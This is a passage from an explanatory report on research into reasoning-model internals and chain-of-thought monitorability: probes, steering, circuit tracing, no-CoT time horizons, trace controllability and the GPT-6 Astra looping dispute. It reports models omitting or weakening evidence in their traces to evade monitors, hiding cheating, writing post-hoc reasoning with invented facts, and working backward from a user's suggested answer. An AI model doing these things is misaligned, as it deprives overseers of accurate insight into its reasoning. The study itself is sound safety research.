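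h → h + αv

To find the direction v, researchers often average the activations from examples of a behaviour and subtract the average from examples without it. Suppose h had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) when a model was confident and (1, 2) when it was not. Then v would be (2, −1), and steering with α = 0.5 would add (1, −0.5) to h. If this changes the model's behaviour, moving h along v can cause that change, but h may never move that far along v without steering.

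In circuit tracing, researchers replace part of the network with components called features, which often respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or rhyming words. They then map which features influenced which others as the network produced an output. The map describes the substitute network, so it can miss or distort what the original does.

### Predicting whether an answer is right

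Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to tell whether the intermediate answers in a trace were correct. They used six open models, five of them distilled from R1, on mathematics and logic problems. They split each trace at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", and another language model labelled the answer in each piece right or wrong. The probes were trained to predict that label from the reasoning model's activations at the end of the piece.

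For the 8-billion-parameter Llama distillation on MATH, the probe's accuracy peaked at 79%, but accuracy is a poor measure here because about 77% of the intermediate answers were right. A better measure is the chance that the probe rates a random right answer above a random wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The probe scored 0.84 on this measure. The probe for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen distillation scored over 0.9 on AIME, though with only 25 test problems.

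The probes were also fairly well calibrated, meaning that of the answers they rated 80% likely to be correct, about 80% were. The average gap between predicted and actual rates was 0.03 for the Llama model on MATH, and between 0.01 and 0.14 across all models and tests.

The probes were often poorly calibrated on kinds of problems they weren't trained on. A probe trained on logic puzzles ranked answers to mathematics problems reasonably well, scoring 0.74 to 0.81, but its probabilities were off by 0.17 to 0.31. A probe trained on GSM8K scored only 0.56 on the logic puzzles.

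Zhang and colleagues then stopped the Llama model at the first answer that a probe rated at least 85% likely to be right. This saved 24% of tokens on MATH and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 90% saved 19% of tokens with no loss of accuracy. With similar token use, stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe.

### Why the checking continues

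Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about correctness but fail to use it. One likely reason is that training gave them little reason to use it. R1's rewards did not favour shorter traces, and the models distilled from it copied its rechecking. The probe also learned what the activations meant from thousands of answers marked right or wrong, and the model may have no mechanism that reads them in the same way. Some rechecking is still sensible, because an answer that is 85% likely to be right is wrong about one time in seven.

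Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, tested whether a model's confidence affects whether it continues reasoning, using three models with 32 billion parameters each. In 84% to 89% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed it about five to nine times on average.

After each proposal, the researchers had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9, and they computed a direction in its internal activity that separated high ratings from low ones. Adding this direction at the end of a proposal made a word such as "Wait" 22 to 34 percentage points less likely to come next, and subtracting it made such a word 36 to 42 points more likely. Steering for the rest of the trace changed accuracy little but had a large effect on length. Steering toward higher confidence shortened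 the trace by an average of 1,323 tokens and about four proposals, while steering toward lower confidence lengthened it by 2,511 tokens and nearly five proposals.

Steering towards confidence from the first token shortened traces by 8% to 20%, but one model's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Starting to steer only after the model had written 5,000 tokens brought that score back to 79.2% but saved fewer tokens.

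Steering shows that confidence can control checking, but Cheng and colleagues caution that the model may not use the confidence direction as strongly in normal operation, so they also measured it without intervening. In Olmo 3 and Qwen3, which were trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, activations further along this direction correlated with stopping (0.49 and 0.64). In the R1 distillation, the correlation was zero. This fits the idea that a distilled model has partly learned to imitate checking without linking it to its own confidence, although three models are too few to establish that.

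The written text also affects when the models stop thinking. When the researchers inserted a sentence declaring confidence after an answer, the models stopped even more often than when steered at that point. Some unsteered traces ended with the model giving up and choosing an answer because it had already spent so long on the problem.

A direction meant to control reflection may also affect other things. *Reflection Steering* (2026) found that the simple difference between reflective and non-reflective activations also contains signals for reasoning in general, so steering along it can remove useful information. The paper's method first subtracts an estimate of the general reasoning signal, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

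### Answers that are readable early

Researchers can also probe for the answer itself. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of finding R1's and GPT-OSS-120B's eventual answer partway through a trace: applying a probe to the activations, making the model answer immediately, and having a second language model report any answer indicated by the text so far.

On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, long before the text revealed the answer. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe's confidence in the eventual answer was over 90% before the trace began and did not change.

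On the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond, all three methods instead started near chance and improved together, so the model seems to have worked out the answer as it wrote. This difference between easier and harder questions was sharp in R1, but in GPT-OSS a sizeable gap between the activations and the text remained even on GPQA.

Whether a reasoning trace contributes to the answer also depends on the model. On MMLU-Redux, probes could decode the answer earlier in the trace for larger models, while probe accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model started near chance. A question that R1 can answer from memory may take a small model many written steps.

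Even on MMLU-Redux, the reasoning in some traces changed the model's answer. On a question about what a print statement does in Python 3, the probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer rose to 90%. The model then wrote about the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to another option.

In R1's traces on this test, changes of course were less than half as common when the probe stayed above 90% throughout (0.020 per step, against 0.045 in the other traces). This supports the view that expressions of doubt often reflect real uncertainty, but not the claim in the paper's summary that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The researchers also found that neither the text nor the probe consistently changed first.

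Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which a model settles on its answer. They cut each trace after every sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence. They kept only traces in which the written steps had clearly helped, so even an early answer depended on some writing. In GPT-OSS-20B, confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, and the jump was typically 4.6 times as large as at any other sentence. GPT-OSS-20B reached that point after 43% to 68% of its tokens, and Gemma 4 after 13% to 23%.

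They then altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on AIME 2025:

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, numbers altered before the jump | Answer unchanged, numbers altered after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues call the text after the jump epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. The table only partly supports this. When they altered the later numbers, the model could still read the intact early working, whereas in the other condition it had only the altered part. Altering half the later numbers also changed 28% of the answers, so the later text has some effect.

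*Drop the Act* (2026) points out that forcing an answer shows when one can be extracted, but not whether the written reasoning produced it. Changing the activations gives better evidence about causes. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that removing the direction associated with the answer changed whether the final answer was right in up to 23% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, and up to 55% for a 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation on a logic test.

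*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) intervened in the opposite way, changing the model's answer by steering along a probe's direction. The probes could decode the final answer before the model had written any reasoning. In some cases the new answer shaped the written reasoning, which contained invented facts that supported the answer or drew a conclusion that did not follow.

### Teaching a skill or teaching its timing

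Steering can also help explain what reasoning training adds to a base model. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tried to turn base models into reasoning models by steering them at the right moments.

They first sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 kinds, according to the activations. For each kind, they trained a direction that makes the base model write that way. The base model then solved new problems while the reasoning model processed the same text. Whenever the two disagreed about the next token, the software checked which kind of sentence the reasoning model's activations indicated and steered the base model towards it. The share of the gain recovered is:

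(steered base model − base model) / (reasoning model − base model)

The three reasoning models below all come from Qwen2.5-32B.

| Reasoning model and its training | Test | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero: reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero: reinforcement learning | MATH-500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
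| R1 distillation: imitation of R1 | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| R1 distillation: imitation of R1 | MATH-500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ: imitation, then reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% | 29% |
| QwQ: imitation, then reinforcement learning | MATH-500 | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three tests, steering recovered an average of 76% of the gain for four models trained only with reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, but that figure matches their results only if QwQ is included. The four distilled models alone average about 8%.

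The results depended heavily on when steering was applied and which kind of sentence it steered towards. For the 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero, steering at random positions recovered 28% of the gain, instead of about 77% on the two tests in the table. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, steering at random positions made the base model slightly worse. Steering towards a randomly chosen kind of sentence recovered only 20% to 28% of the gain.

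These results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while imitating a stronger model can teach it new ones. This makes sense because reinforcement learning can only reward what the model itself writes, whereas imitation pushes it towards another model's text. The pass@k results for distilled models also fit this explanation. Learning when to use existing behaviours can still be a large improvement, and it raised the base model's score on MATH-500 by 21 points.

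The evidence is narrower than the paper's title. It covers school and competition mathematics with at most 2,048 tokens per answer, and only one family of models trained purely with reinforcement learning. For the two largest of these models, about half the gain on the harder tests remained unexplained, so training may have taught them new skills. The low figures for distilled models could also mean the researchers failed to find the right directions. R1 had both kinds of training, so neither average applies to it directly.

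### Three calculations in Claude

Circuit tracing can follow a particular calculation inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that written steps that looked similar could come from very different internal processes.

| Problem | What Claude wrote | What the circuit indicated |
|---|---|---|
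| √0.64 | A calculation of the square root | Claude did compute the square root of 64 |
| cos(23423) | That it had used a calculator, which it did not have | No visible calculation; Claude was probably guessing |
| 5 × cos(23423), where the user suggests the answer is 4 | That the cosine is 0.8, which it would then multiply by 5 | Claude divided the suggested 4 by 5 to get 0.8 |

In the last case, Claude calculated the cosine from the suggested answer, although its written steps run in the opposite direction. To check this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "4", "5" and dividing by 5 in the original model, which moved its output away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, Claude's working changed to reach the new one. On the square root, Claude gave the right answer whatever the user suggested.

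The hint experiments showed that models often leave out what influenced them, and these cases show how an influence can produce the steps themselves. However, the examples were chosen because the method worked on them, and it gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts tried. The method also could not explain why Claude attended to the suggestion. Claude 3.5 Haiku was not trained to write long reasoning traces, so the examples do not show how often a reasoning model works backwards.

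### Describing a frontier model's activations in words

By 2026, Anthropic was using such methods to examine new models before release. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that, in its alignment assessment, Anthropic used circuit tracing and other tools that read activations.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer tool that translates activations into sentences. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. More accurate reconstructions receive a higher reward. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

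The researchers tried the method on Opus 4.6 with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the description already included "rabbit", the rhyme that would finish the next one. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, this changed the ending of the poem as intended, often to "mouse" or "house".

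The tool's descriptions also included information missing from the model's written output. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Other descriptions indicated that the model suspected it was being tested, even though it did not mention this. Such descriptions were more common on tests than in ordinary use, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

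The descriptions can get details wrong. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and check them with other methods. They have no independent record of what the model suspected, so they can test whether the descriptions vary as expected but cannot directly confirm any one of them.

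## Reasoning without written steps across model generations

Researchers can detect unwritten reasoning in a single model by reading its activations. They can also track it across generations without looking inside the network, by testing how hard a problem each new model can solve when it writes nothing before its answer. This no-CoT ability rose sharply in 2026. CoT controllability, which is how far a model can obey instructions about what its trace may contain, also rose sharply that year, but less steadily.

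### Turning difficulty into minutes

A score of 80% without written steps means little on its own, because it could come from school arithmetic or from olympiad problems. Researchers therefore rate each problem by how long a skilled person would need to solve it. They make the model answer at once, then fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as the human time rises:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

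Here t is the time a person needs and s sets how steeply the curve falls. The model succeeds half the time when t = h, so h is its 50% time horizon. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* fits a curve of this kind to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, after correcting for lucky guesses. In its main fit, h is 18.7 minutes and s is 0.554, which gives these success rates:

| Time a person needs | Success rate on the fitted curve |
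|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 90% |
| 1.5 minutes | 80% |
| 4 minutes | 70% |
| 18.7 minutes | 50% |
| 1 hour | 34% |

The horizon is the problem length at which Astra's success rate is 50%, so Astra can still fail shorter problems and solve longer ones. On this curve, it fails three in ten four-minute problems and solves a third of the hour-long ones.

### Forty minutes of mathematics in one answer

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

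No-CoT ability changed the most abruptly. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No earlier model in the institute's tests had got beyond about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of the problems' difficulty and cover only mathematics. Human time is also a rough guide to how much computing a problem requires, since a student may spend half an hour looking for a trick that a model recalls immediately.

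*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers more subjects, with 37 sets of tasks. The prompt instructed Astra to give its final answer as the first token, without planning or checking, and usage records confirmed that it produced no hidden reasoning tokens. The post estimates that Astra's overall horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. On competition mathematics, the estimate was about 24 minutes, with a range of 17 to 41 minutes that just includes AISI's figure.

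The overall estimate is fragile because the tasks were too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the task sets, so there was little decline to fit a curve to. A fit to only the real short-answer tasks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours with almost no upper bound. The researchers got the 18.7-minute figure only after adding ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assuming that Astra would fail all of them. The estimate is 1.1 hours with one imaginary set and 16 minutes with twenty.

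The horizon also varies enormously between subjects:

| Task | Correct without written steps | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77% | 24 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles | 55% | 6 minutes |
| Sudoku | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Tower of London, a relative of Tower of Hanoi | 70% | 17 seconds |
| KenKen, an arithmetic grid puzzle | 15% | 15 seconds |

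Across the sets that gave a usable horizon, the median was only 2 to 3 minutes, so the forty-minute figure describes Astra's mathematical reasoning, not its reasoning in general.

Astra scored 89% on GPQA Diamond without writing any steps, while DeepSeek-R1, one of the first reasoning models, scored 71.5% with a full trace. Astra may have memorized some of the answers, because the GPQA questions have been public for years. Memorization is a less likely explanation for its results on another task, in which it followed chains of up to ten lookups, each depending on the one before, without error. Transformers with a fixed number of layers provably fail on some kinds of chains once the chains are long enough, but Astra can evidently handle ten lookups.

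Meaningless extra tokens helped too. When the researchers placed the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition problem, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 89.5%. Extending the sequence to 1,000 did not raise accuracy further. Gains on GPQA Diamond were under 4 points. On a numerical test of strategic scheming, ten filler tokens lowered accuracy by 14 points. As in the earlier experiments with dots, the model seems able to use the extra positions for calculation on some tasks.

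### Obeying instructions about the trace

A model that can control what goes into its trace could, in principle, keep incriminating reasoning out of it. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (OpenAI, March 2026) measures this control with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain words or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

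The 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They had usually understood the instruction, and many wrote in the trace that they were breaking it but continued anyway. Telling a model that someone was monitoring its reasoning raised the score only slightly. An automated search found prompts that raised it further, but these worked poorly on new kinds of instruction.

Larger models had somewhat more control, and longer thinking reduced it. OpenAI followed only one model through training, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model learning mathematics, and reinforcement learning reduced its control score by a factor of more than ten.

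By December, AISI had found recent models better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning. They still had trouble doing so consistently over traces of tens of thousands of words, according to 凤凰网科技. This may be because longer traces give a model more chances to slip. If a model obeys an instruction throughout 95% of thousand-word passages, and its slips are independent, it will get through thirty passages in a row only 21% of the time.

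The two results are compatible because OpenAI described models from March, while AISI compared model generations. They don't give a single growth rate, though, because AISI asked models to omit content, while many of OpenAI's instructions concerned style. AISI's result also applies only to models explicitly told to omit content, and the institute has no figures on how often models withhold content in ordinary use.

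Controllability has not risen steadily with each release either. Cheng wrote in October 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro still had more control over its trace than any current model, and that weaker Gemini models also had more control than OpenAI's models. A model's training may therefore matter as much as its generation. Nobody noticed Gemini 3.1 Pro's level of control when it came out because the test did not yet exist.

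GPT-6 Astra shows the change within one developer's line of models. OpenAI reports in the model card, quoted by The Stack, that Astra can control its trace to avoid detection when told that a monitor is present or when directed to evade one. The resulting traces are shorter, often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs, and are sometimes empty. Tomek Korbak, who worked on the reassuring March study, wrote that monitoring traces "has no good substitute now" and that the trend deeply worried him.

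### What raises each ability

Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI investigated the causes in November 2026 by studying four parts of a model's development and measuring no-CoT ability and CoT controllability.

| Part of development | What they found |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Lower perplexity in the base model improves no-CoT ability |
| Architecture | Some changes improve no-CoT ability |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase CoT controllability |
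| Training on model-generated data | Can increase CoT controllability |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and the basic aim of pretraining is to lower it. This improves the model's ability to reason without a written chain of thought (no-CoT), plausibly because books and web pages often print a result without the working. To predict the result well, the model has to calculate it internally before outputting the next token.

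This makes the trend hard to avoid, because developers can't easily give up better prediction. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity do better without written steps after fine-tuning, and asks every frontier developer to publish the relationship, as OpenAI has. The correlation doesn't by itself show that better prediction is the cause, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and to differ in other ways.

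The finding on reinforcement learning and the March finding that OLMo's controllability collapsed during training may both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. Wang and colleagues claim only that reinforcement learning can raise controllability. OLMo trained on mathematics alone, where nothing rewards following instructions about style, and longer traces give a model more chances to break those instructions. Reinforcement learning that covers many kinds of task could have the opposite effect.

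### Why both are only proxies

In AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), monitorability covers what people can tell from a system's actions and outputs as well as its trace. Neither no-CoT ability nor controllability measures it directly. Wang and colleagues call both imperfect proxies, but conclude from the two together that as models become more capable, they will become harder to monitor through their traces.

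No-CoT ability is what a model could do without written reasoning. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem this way may still write out every step, in which case a monitor would lose no information. Even with very little no-CoT ability, a model can still leave a simple influence out of its written reasoning, as the experiments with hints showed, because following a hint requires no intermediate steps.

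Controllability has a similar gap. A model that can avoid a word on request may never have a reason to hide anything, while one that fails to write in lowercase may still omit its misbehaviour from its reasoning because training has penalised mentions of it. Such an omission occurred in Google's small training run, although nobody had instructed the model to conceal its cheating. OpenAI acknowledges that low controllability therefore can't guarantee monitorability, and adds that an ideal test would use models that pursue harmful goals of their own accord.

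The proxies can't replace direct tests of monitors, such as those Guan and colleagues ran, but they can show that a model has become able to reason without its trace, or to edit it, before any monitor starts missing things.

### Continuous thoughts and looped layers

The unwritten reasoning described so far happens within a single pass through the network, but developers can also build models that carry unwritten results from one pass to the next.

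Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta published in 2024, lets a model reason without writing out its steps. It feeds the model's top-layer activations, which the researchers called continuous thoughts, back in as the next input instead of picking a token. The model repeats this for several steps before it returns to words. During training, continuous thoughts gradually replace the written steps of worked solutions.

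Reasoning in activations instead of written tokens lets a model carry more information in each step, but nobody can read those steps as text. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a list of several thousand activations can hold far more, including several possible next steps at once.

Looped models still produce a written reasoning trace, but they do more computation before each token by running the same block of layers repeatedly. Researchers have trained looped language models with several billion parameters on more than half a trillion tokens, well beyond the small models in the theoretical work. Some looped models learn to repeat the block fewer times on simple inputs and more on hard ones, so the token count doesn't show how they allocate computation.

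A rough calculation shows how looping can shorten a trace. The longest chain of dependent calculations in a response is about

written tokens × layers × loops

A model with 60 layers that writes 2,000 tokens can perform up to 120,000 sequential layer computations. If it runs those layers four times per token, it can perform the same number in 500 tokens, and a monitor would have a quarter as much text to read.

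### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance and would make the model reveal less of its thinking. The technique was recurrent depth, also called looping. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the article compared it to a design published in 2025.

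In *Red Alert*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called trace monitoring a slender thread but one of the best available, and thought that sacrificing it for a possibly small gain in performance was dangerous. He quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was alarmed by what the model could do, however it was built. In a post quoted in TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), he wrote that it appeared to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head".

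Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that he wanted to prevent a "race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting. According to Fortune (2026), he and several colleagues said that OpenAI had limited its use of the looped architecture. Their reply implies some looping but does not describe the model, and draganover still called the design "reportedly" looped in December. Pachocki was also one of about 40 people who wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper that recommended developers consider how their design decisions affect monitoring.

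Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, pointed out that looping adds hidden computation before each token, as ordinary layers do. The model may therefore need fewer written steps, but looping does not suppress the written trace. Making a model larger has the same effect. This weakens the case for treating looping as a unique red line, but it also means that traces can lose content through ordinary progress. Astra's no-CoT ability could come from looping, better pretraining or both, and the published results can't distinguish between these explanations.

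AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

### What this does to counts of tokens and checks

Much of the research on thinking budgets measures thought in tokens. This works tolerably well for comparing traces of different lengths from one model, but less well for comparing model generations. If a newer model solves a problem in 500 tokens and an older one needs 5,000, the newer model may have found a shorter method, or it may have done most of the same work in its layers. Astra's gain from counting to 500 shows the opposite problem, since those tokens added computation but no readable reasoning.

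An effort setting can be misleading in the same way. In ARC Prize's tests of Astra with notes only, the run with effort set to "none" cost $49,791 and scored far lower than the run at maximum effort, which cost $26,098. The model thought less on each turn with effort set to "none", but it may have needed more turns. Neither run tests no-CoT ability, because the model could still write notes between turns.

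Astra's notes also show that written reasoning can become harder to follow even when it remains visible. Astra tracked one game in its own shorthand, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". A person who knows the game can work out that this is an ordered plan for moving coloured parts, but the note doesn't include any reason why the plan should work.

Counts of self-reflection also miss comparisons between possible answers that a model makes within its layers, because these leave no "wait" or repeated answer in the text. A model that avoids a mistake before writing it down has nothing to correct. If a new model writes fewer checks than its predecessor, it may be checking less, making fewer mistakes, or doing more of its checking within its layers. Distinguishing these explanations requires experiments on the model's activations, which outsiders can run only on models with public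 weights.
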